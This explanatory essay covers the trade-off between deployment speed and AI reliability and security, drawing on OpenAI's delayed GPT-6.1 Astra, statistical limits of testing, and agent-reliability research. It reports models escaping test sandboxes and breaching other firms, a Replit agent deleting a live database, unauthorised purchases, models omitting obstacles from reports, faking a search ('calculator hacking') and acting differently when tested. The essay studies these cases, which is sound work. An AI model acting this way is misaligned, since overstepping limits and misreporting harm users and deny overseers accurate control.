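# Speed of innovation against reliability and security in deploying AI systems

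## What is traded when an AI system is deployed early

Companies that build or use AI systems must decide how soon to deploy a new one. Waiting allows more time for testing and repairs and lets other people prepare, but it delays any good the system would do. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on difficult tasks. But according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what work it had done.

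### The terms

*Deployment* means putting an AI system to real work, whether inside the company that built it or with outside users. *Release* is narrower and means making a model available to people outside the company. A company can therefore deploy a model before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it held back. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that its staff had Astra weeks before customers did.

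A *frontier model* is one whose general capability is at or near the highest available at the time. A model can lose the label quickly as more capable ones are released. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and by mid-November was calling a successor its new frontier model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. A chatbot asked for a train to Leeds lists departures, whereas an agent may buy a ticket and charge the traveller's card. A traveller who notices an error in the chatbot's list loses a little time, but an agent that buys the wrong ticket has already charged the card by the time anyone reads about it.

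*Reliability* is how consistently and predictably a system does its task despite ordinary variation and faults, and how limited the harm is when it fails. A bus that leaves at 8:05 every morning is more reliable than one that leaves at 8:05 on average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents. An average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails on particular, foreseeable tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. A firm can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails on, but it has to check everything the second one does. The paper also treats reliability as separate from capability, so a system that can do only a few things can still be very reliable at them.

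*Robustness*, one part of reliability, is a system's ability to maintain its performance when its inputs or surroundings change. For example, a customer-service agent lacks robustness if it handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan".

*Security* is how well a system withstands people who deliberately try to misuse or subvert it. Suppose one phrasing in a million makes an assistant disclose another customer's records. Honest customers will almost never type it, so the assistant looks dependable by ordinary measures, but an attacker who discovers it can use it repeatedly. Reliability depends on how often a fault turns up among normal requests, but security depends on whether the fault exists at all and how hard it is to find. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave deliberate attacks out of their measurements, so a good score on their scale is not evidence that a system can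 resist one.

Reliability and security can also change separately from one version to the next. thezvi's blog commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model). On most of OpenAI's tests of whether a model acts as its users intend, the two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were easier to *jailbreak* (get to break their own rules through a specially written request). OpenAI saw this in testing and adjusted what the models refuse, which thezvi considers a partial fix.

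A *dual-use capability* can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In AI the standard case is finding flaws in software, since a flaw that a browser's maker could repair is also one that a thief could use to break in. *Safeguards* are measures that limit misuse or unauthorised action, such as classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. They can also hinder legitimate users, as when a bank delays an honest customer's unusually large transfer until it has confirmed it by telephone. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on high-risk security requests in GPT-6.2. The company acknowledged that this obstructs some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

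### What early deployment gains and costs, and for whom

Early deployment brings people the benefits of a system sooner. Within days of GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI listed customers who were using it to make better use of graphics chips and to find discrepancies in financial statements. A vendor's customer list doesn't measure the gains, but it indicates that they go mostly to the firms that deploy the system and then to the people those firms serve. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's price for developers is 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, so a firm whose work suits the new model pays more than it needs to for each month it delays switching.

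The developer gains revenue, a position in a market where rivals are selling to the same buyers, and information. Real users bring requests that no tester thought of, and some of their complaints become tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) built on cases that users had flagged. It also includes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, the company's programming tool. OpenAI says the simulation covered more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. This second source of information required no release, which somewhat weakens the argument that a developer must ship in order to learn. The argument keeps some force because OpenAI's programmers are not representative of the public, and few of them were trying to defraud anyone.

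The first risk to weigh against these gains is faults that nobody has found yet. Rabanser and colleagues cite three systems that looked capable in internal assessments but failed in use. An AI assistant from Replit, a programming platform, deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the required confirmation. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses advice that was illegal to follow. The immediate loss or risk fell on the owner of the data, the person whose money was spent, and any business that trusted the chatbot, rather than on the developers' engineers.

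Users also have to spend effort checking an AI system's answers, even when those answers are correct. Rabanser and colleagues cite a survey by the AI developer Anthropic of more than 80,000 people around the world. Respondents' most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of verifying answers.

The second risk is attack. A released system faces far more attackers than a test team has members, and they can keep trying as long as it stays online. The deploying firm and its customers bear most of the harm because attackers are after their records and accounts.

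Some harm reaches people who never chose to use the system. CBS News reports that in the summer of 2026 two models under test at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environment, gained internet access and breached Hugging Face, another AI company. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) mentions an experimental model that accessed the database of an Australian health system, whose patients had no contract with OpenAI or say in its schedule.

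Finally, others can copy what a developer makes available. One method is *distillation*, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation in GPT-6.2. A successful copy takes business from the developer. It may also put other people at risk by reproducing a dangerous ability without the original's safeguards.

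A little algebra helps to fix what is at stake in the timing. Let *b* be the benefit that a week of use would bring, and let *H(t)* be the harm to expect if the system goes into use after *t* weeks of preparation. One more week of waiting is worthwhile as long as

*H(t) − H(t+1) > b*,

that is, as long as the extra week removes more expected harm than it forgoes in benefit. Two things complicate this simple rule. Expected harm does not fall merely because time passes. Someone has to use the week for tests or repairs, or outsiders have to use it to strengthen their own defences, and some faults will show up only in real use however long the developer waits.

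Different parties also count different things in *b* and *H*. A developer counts its revenue as benefit, and counts as harm mainly what will harm the developer itself through lawsuits, lost customers or embarrassment. It counts a breach at an uninvolved company only to the extent that the breach has these effects. A developer that correctly judges its own interests can therefore still deploy too early for everybody else. It can also deploy too late, because much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer anything.

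Software security gives the clearest example of such people. Infobae reports that when the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw, already on people's phones, let a malicious app on a popular mobile operating system read private data without permission. If a defender with an equally good tool had looked a month earlier, the repair could have begun that much sooner, and the phones' owners would have been exposed for less time without knowing that anything had changed.

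An attacker with the same tool would have made matters worse. In OpenAI's own test on recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A delay withholds that improvement from both defenders and attackers, and whether it does more good than harm depends on which of them would have had access and how quickly they would have acted.

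Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If that model counts as the replacement for an October release, customers waited somewhere between two and a half weeks and just under seven. That is a modest delay, though OpenAI could not have been sure in September that it would be so short.

### Three decisions: training, release and adoption

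Arguments about speed often conflate a developer's decisions to train and release a model with a customer's decision to adopt it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI made the training and release decisions separately, within days of each other and for different reasons.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which an agent got around its internet block during a training run and reached a public chatbot. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had further precautions in place.

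The release decision applied only to GPT-6.1 Astra and did not end work on the model. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the training pause did not affect this model and that OpenAI expected to train the model's base further to make new GPT-6 models. Bloomberg reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, after cutting off the models' internet access.

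Each of these decisions controls a different risk, so it matters which one a critic has in mind. Holding back a release protects prospective users and keeps the model from outside criminals, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the models responsible were still being tested. Pausing training does not help a customer whose current system already has a flaw. A developer can also release a model in stages. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6, a model from earlier in 2026, as a preview, and said in the system card that it would continue testing during the preview while it worked towards broader availability.

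Customers decide whether to adopt a new model, and they know things the developer does not: which tasks it will do, how much harm a mistake would do, and how well their present arrangement works. A consultancy that looks for software flaws for clients might sensibly stay with GPT-6 Astra rather than move to GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI admits that the newer model is less useful for permitted security work. An accounting firm might switch at once for the lower price and better spreadsheets. Neither firm has to judge whether OpenAI should have trained the newer model.

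### Why a new model is not an ordinary new version

When an engineer changes ordinary software, a record shows exactly which lines of code they edited, so a tester can concentrate on the functions that those lines affect. Updates can still cause unexpected problems, but the tester has a list of what to check first.

The developer of a language model knows what it trained the model to do, but has to discover the model's other behaviours by testing it. Training adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs score better on examples and graded attempts. No single parameter stands for "ask before spending money", and further training towards one goal can also change behaviours that nobody meant to change.

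OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, for example, compares the new models with their GPT-5.1 counterparts on a set of known jailbreaks. The "thinking" version was more resistant than its predecessor, but the "instant" version was less resistant. OpenAI found that some of the drop came from grading mistakes. The rest appeared to be a real decline on some requests about illicit activity, which OpenAI said it would investigate for future updates.

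Models' adherence to instructions has been just as uneven. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended in programming tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still at low rates. GPT-6 Astra then stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the company's standard. The GPT-6.2 models roughly matched GPT-6 Astra on most such tests but more often omitted obstacles they had met from reports on their work. OpenAI was testing its own products, and the set of tests changed along the way, so the results do not form a reliable trend. They still show that a buyer cannot assume the next version will keep the good behaviour of the last.

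Jain's account of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests one way such changes arise. He described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", a tendency to stop when a task meets friction. Error messages and requests for permission are both friction, so training that rewards an agent for getting past errors could plausibly also teach it to get past requests for permission. It is uncertain whether this happened with Astra, and InfoCity reports that OpenAI was planning further research to find the root causes of the model's problems.

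## What testing before release can show

Developers have to test a new model to learn how it behaves, so the value of delaying release depends largely on what tests can reveal. Suppose a team gives a model 3,000 tasks and sees no failure of the kind it fears. The model may never fail in that way, but a model that fails once in 5,000 tasks would also show no failures more than half the time. The team can calculate how high the failure rate would have to be for a result of no failures to be surprising.

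### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the model fails on any one task. It succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and if the tasks are independent, it succeeds on all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally count a result as surprising when its probability is below 5%, so the highest failure rate that fits a clean test is the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

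Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and the upper bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Drug companies use this rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

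After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If people then use the model 10 million times a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, but the team can't rule out 10,000 from these tests. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the team needs about 3 million trials without a failure, and a model right at that limit would still fail ten times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm each failure does, since ten bad restaurant recommendations matter far less than ten deleted databases.

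The rule holds only under certain conditions, which AI testing often violates. One is that the trials are independent. A team that writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times has 3,000 tests, but if all the rewordings of a scenario pass or fail together, those tests give only as much information as 30 would, and the bound is about 10%.

The tests also have to resemble real use. If a fault appears only in long conversations, tests made of single questions will not find it. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic made the similar criticism that a model may answer a first request properly and then give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context. Attackers look for requests that make the model fail, so their use does not resemble the tests.

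Test results apply only to the system the team tested. Adding a tool, changing the standing instructions, training it further or, strictly speaking, fixing a fault makes it a different system. A team that finds a fault on test 2,900 and fixes it has to restart its count of tests from zero.

Finally, a failure has to be noticed to be counted. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of any "no events" claim to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. In AI testing, another model often checks for failures. If it catches only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

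### Why testing cannot establish very high dependability

Engineers who built computers for aircraft and nuclear plants faced the same arithmetic decades ago, with much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run on average for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even a tester running 10,000 copies at once could expect to wait 114 years to see a single failure.

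Engineers sometimes predict a program's failure rate by plotting how it falls as they remove bugs and extending the curve. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on under 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach its target failure rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs in use but can process them quickly in tests. A developer of language models has some of this advantage, because it can run many copies of a model at once and test a million requests without waiting for customers to send them. It still has to check the answers, and Butler and Finelli note that checking often takes longer than running the program.

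In the same year Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from *Bayesian* statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t₀* hours without failure. The chance that it will run for a further *t* hours is then

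*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*).

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. A tester who wants an even chance of a million more hours must either watch the program for a million hours or already have strong reasons to trust it. If the tester runs it for only a thousand hours, they must more or less believe from the start that it will last the million.

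Highly dependable software is still possible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990, but they argue that nobody could have known the switches were so dependable before years of use. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is somewhat more hopeful. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts that doing so is practical in every case.

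When nobody can show that a program is reliable enough, designers can rely on it less. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so anyone who needed greater reliability had to add separate protection. A firm can similarly rely less on an AI agent by requiring a person to approve each payment.

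### How much an old version's record is worth

Past versions are one possible source of the prior trust that Littlewood and Strigini require. If a developer's last *n* products all met a standard, and the observer began with no opinion, the chance that the next one will meet it is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

After three good models in a row, the formula gives a probability of four in five that the next will be good, and after ten, eleven in twelve. Even these figures are probably too high, because the formula assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They also cite large systems in which, after a long history of repairs, the next repair was as likely to make matters worse as better.

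Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, ranging from sexual content to deceiving the user about the use of tools. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of nine kinds changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and the other eleven changed by more. GPT-5.2's rates were therefore a decent first guess for nearly half the categories, but anyone relying on them alone could not have known which categories those were.

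### Forecasting failures before they happen

Recording each test as a pass or a fail discards information. A model may refuse a dangerous request on the first attempt and answer the identical request on the thousandth, because it chooses its words partly at random. In the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this hidden variation to estimate risks at a scale they have not tested.

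They first measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. They can do this directly by collecting many answers and counting how many show it. In most of their experiments, they instead used the probability that the model assigned to one specific harmful text, which takes less computation. They keep the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). When they plot the highest scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts, the points fall roughly on a straight line, which they extend to the number of prompts expected in use.

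The danger can grow quickly with the number of prompts, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer 0.03% of the time, and the worst of 1,000 does so 1.8% of the time. The natural logarithms of those probabilities are about −8 and −4, so multiplying the number of prompts by ten has halved the logarithm. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the worst of 10,000 prompts will produce a harmful answer about 14% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 37%. A tester who tried each of the first 100 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

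Small risks add up even when no single prompt is especially bad. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000 in tests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, however, the average error was around fiftyfold. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more serious error because a developer that underestimates a risk may release the model.

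The largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, from 100 prompts to about 100,000. The researchers expect the method to work for billions of prompts but have not been able to check. The method also relies on only ten measurements and assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the tested ones, which is not the case when a criminal learns from each refusal.

To get realistic prompts, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take recent conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model grades it. The share of bad replies serves as a forecast of the share after release, and OpenAI can then compare it with real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

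For misbehaviours whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In categories where OpenAI also had a conventional test built from difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the conventional test 54%, little better than chance. The rates it predicted were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Overall, it was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. It did better than that assumption in the categories where the rate had changed, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

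The simulation also made one serious error, underestimating how often GPT-5.4 would engage in *calculator hacking*. In this behavior, first seen in GPT-5.1, a model uses the web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, including the pipeline that generated the replies, and say they have since addressed that part. Tools remain difficult to simulate because an agent's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed, and giving an untested model access to the real ones would defeat the purpose of testing it first.

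The rule of three still limits what realistic simulations can show. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues recommend separate tests for rare and severe failures.

### Models that recognise a test

Even well-chosen tests can give misleading results if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. The evidence that models can recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence that doing so changes their behaviour.

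Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". The model labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones, which is a good reason to use simulated conversations for testing.

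A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 would scheme or cheat, its written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports such remarks in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation.

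*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results on whether this awareness changes what models do. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that it had little effect on the benchmark answers of open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download). *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) suggests a possible reason for the disagreement. Models tend to comply with requests when they think a test measures their abilities, but tend to do the opposite when they think it measures their safety. These effects could offset each other in a study that combines the two cases, so it might find almost no effect even if both were large.

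*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that counting how often a model mentions being tested may be an unreliable way to tell whether it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer without mentioning that they were being tested.

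A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make a fix look more effective than it is. When OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, the models took fewer covert actions but also became more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* notes that part of the improvement may have come from that awareness. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three may therefore give an upper limit only on how often a model fails when it thinks it is being tested.

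### How long testers get

Longer and more varied tests would help with several of these problems, but testers do not always have time for them. In 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. By July 2026, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers were getting days instead of the weeks they once had. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model, with a cap on use, so they ran out of requests before they had tested everything they wanted to.

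Testers were also short of money. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that he had been asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, built on serious unpublished flaws. A single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the other bidders. Testers want more time and access, so their complaints are not neutral evidence. But usage caps do limit what they can show. By the rule of three, a tester allowed a tenth of the requests can establish only an upper bound on the failure rate that is ten times as high.

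Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios that outside testers get short test periods and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. Testers who depend on being invited back are in a weak position to demand more time.

More testing time just before release would not address risks that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer's staff may have been using it for weeks, and the Hugging Face breach happened even earlier, during testing. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models during training and internal use. Apollo's part involves six people for four months,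 according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and that this slows its releases. However, it does not always finish testing before a release, as the GPT-5.6 preview showed.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal minimum. A developer would have to test a new model for at least ten days before its own staff could use it for anything else, and the period might eventually rise to 90. Her reason for lengthening it is that more capable models have problems that short tests may not reveal, such as those that arise when many agents work together, when a task runs for a long time or when a model keeps memories.

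### What another week of testing buys

Common faults turn up early, so each further week of the same testing tends to find less. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with the records of a command and control system. By its 40th failure, after 6,380 units of running time, the program was averaging 289 units between failures. By its 130th, after 74,364 units, it was averaging 1,054. The average time between failures had grown less than fourfold while total running time had grown nearly twelvefold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

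Suppose a model has three faults, which appear in 1 request in 1,000, 1 in 100,000, and 1 in 10 million. A team runs 70,000 realistic tests a week and fully fixes every fault it finds. The chance that a fault with rate *r* survives *n* tests is about e^(−*rn*). If people use the model 10 million times a day, the expected number of daily failures falls as follows as testing continues.

| Weeks of testing | Expected failures a day in use | Removed by the latest week |
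|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,101 | – |
| 1 | 51 | 10,050 |
| 2 | 26 | 25 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |

The first week of testing is clearly worth the delay unless the failures are trivial. Whether the fourth is worth it depends on how much harm six failures a day would do. Customers would probably rather have the model if each failure is a clumsy sentence, but if each one sends somebody's medical records to a stranger, another week is a small delay by comparison.

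The rarest fault would cause only about one failure a day, so it barely changes the totals, but that failure might be the worst. After four weeks of testing, the team has less than a 3% chance of having found it. The team would need 30 million tests for a 95% chance, which would take more than eight years at the same pace.

More computers could considerably shorten the testing of short requests, provided the team could also check the answers. A tester with ten times the access may therefore not need ten times the weeks. Calendar time matters more for an agent meant to work on its own for two weeks, because testers can't observe the second week until the first is over.

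Choosing the tests differently can help even more. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the kinds of conversation in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the bias. If the team in the example guessed correctly what sort of request triggered the rarest fault, and made such requests a thousand times as common in its tests as in real use, it would almost certainly find the fault within a week. If it guessed wrong, the extra week would probably find nothing, and the team would see the same result as it would from a safe model.

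## Whether newer models are more reliable, and what breaks in an upgrade

A new model usually replaces one that people already use, so customers want to know whether it is more reliable than the old one and whether it can still do everything the old one did. Average test scores rise with most releases, but a model can score higher on average without being more reliable or keeping all of the old model's abilities.

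### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They took four dimensions of reliability from the engineering of aircraft, nuclear plants and cars. *New Paper*, their summary for general readers, says those fields had arrived at the same four independently. The group divided the four dimensions into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

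| Dimension | What the measures record |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way; whether they use the same kinds of action; whether the actions come in the same order; how much cost and time vary |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail; when data formats or tool names change; when the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate; whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails; a score that combines the two |
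| Safety | How often the agent keeps to its rules; how much harm it does when it breaks them |

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the other 26. An agent that confidently solves a task will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The agents' confidence matched their results better once the faulty tasks were removed.

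Every agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the model's *temperature* to zero, so that it always chose the most probable next word. Most of the remaining variation then came from the hardware and how busy the servers were. In further runs, they made tools fail one time in five, changed details such as date formats, and reworded each request five ways. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, checked the transcripts for broken rules.

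### Two agents with the same accuracy

The central measure is outcome consistency. If *p* is an agent's true success rate on a task, the task contributes

(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves contributes 1, as does a task that it always fails. A task that it solves half the time contributes 0.

Suppose Agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Each task contributes (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, so Agent A scores 0.64. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the other 10%, so it scores 1. Both agents are 90% accurate. But if each agent attempts a randomly chosen task five times, the probability of succeeding every time is 0.9⁵, or 59%, for Agent A and 90% for Agent B.

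Agent B is easier to manage because its failures are foreseeable, but Agent A's owner can run it three times and take the majority answer, which will be right 97% of the time if the errors are independent. Repetition doesn't help Agent B. Even for Agent A, this method works only when the attempts have no effects of their own. If each attempt issued an airline refund, for example, the customer could be refunded three times.

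The formula gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every task, so weak agents can look very consistent. It also tends to score agents above their true consistency, because five attempts will sometimes have the same outcome by luck. Agent A would score about 0.71 on average, and an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0.2 rather than 0. The group misstated this calculation in an earlier preprint and later corrected it, so scores quoted from the preprint need checking against the published version.

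### What two years of releases changed

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall score. That score rose only a little across 24 months of releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes steady behaviour easier, while GAIA's use of the open web leaves more ways to go wrong.

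In Princeton's online *Consistency on GAIA* results, the most consistent agent was right only 34.7% of the time. Its figures match those on Princeton's *Agent* page for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Another agent on the list was right 71.5% of the time, more than twice as often, but its overall reliability score was only 0.10 higher, at 0.82 against o1's 0.72.

These two agents had the same outcome consistency, 0.70, but the more accurate one was less consistent in the order of its actions, scoring 0.54 to o1's 0.72. An agent that varies the order of its actions is harder to audit, though a customer who only wants the right answer may not care. That customer will care that o1's repeated results were mostly failures and the other agent's were mostly successes, a difference the consistency score doesn't measure.

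The results on the airline tasks are similar, although the best agent there was both consistent and accurate. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives it a consistency of 0.82 and an accuracy of 83.1%. Further down the list, two agents tie at a consistency of 0.76, although one has an accuracy of 32.1% and the other 80.8%.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between attempts. Part of the reason is probably also that smaller models fail some tasks every time, which counts as consistency. The researchers give this explanation for agents that were more consistent on the hardest GAIA questions.

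Newer models did improve clearly in *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual success. If a well-calibrated agent gives 100 answers with 80% confidence in each, about 80 will be right. Claude models were the best calibrated, but every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench. Air Canada's chatbot showed the danger of confident errors when it wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to compensate him.

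A well-calibrated agent may still give no indication of which answers are wrong. If it gives 100 answers, is 80% sure of each and gets 80 right, it is well calibrated, but the user has to check all 100 to find the 20 mistakes. Agents' ability to tell likely successes from likely failures did not improve noticeably on GAIA, and some of the newest models were worse at it. It generally improved on τ-bench, but it started low, and for most models there, discarding the least confident answers would have been no better than discarding answers at random.

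Most agents recovered well when a tool failed or a data format changed, but they had more trouble with rewording. Several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA when the researchers rephrased the questions without changing their meaning, though the latest models generally did somewhat better. Rewording hurt most of the leading models less on the airline tasks, where an agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few actions to choose from. On the open web, the same misreading may lead to an entirely different search.

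The newest models also broke the fewest rules. When agents broke one on τ-bench, they most often charged or refunded the wrong amount. Serious violations were rare, but the sample is too small to show how rare. By the rule of three, an agent that broke no rules in 130 attempts could still have a violation rate as high as about 2%. If the five attempts at each task tend to have the same result, the evidence is closer to 26 independent tests, and the bound rises to about 12%.

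The safety score is 1 minus the product of how often violations occur and their average severity. An agent that commits a minor violation, weighted 0.25, in 8% of tasks therefore scores 0.98. An agent that commits a serious violation, weighted 1, in 2% of tasks gets the same score, though few airlines would consider the two equally safe. The researchers also report frequency and severity separately, and they leave safety out of the overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere cannot hide rare but serious violations.

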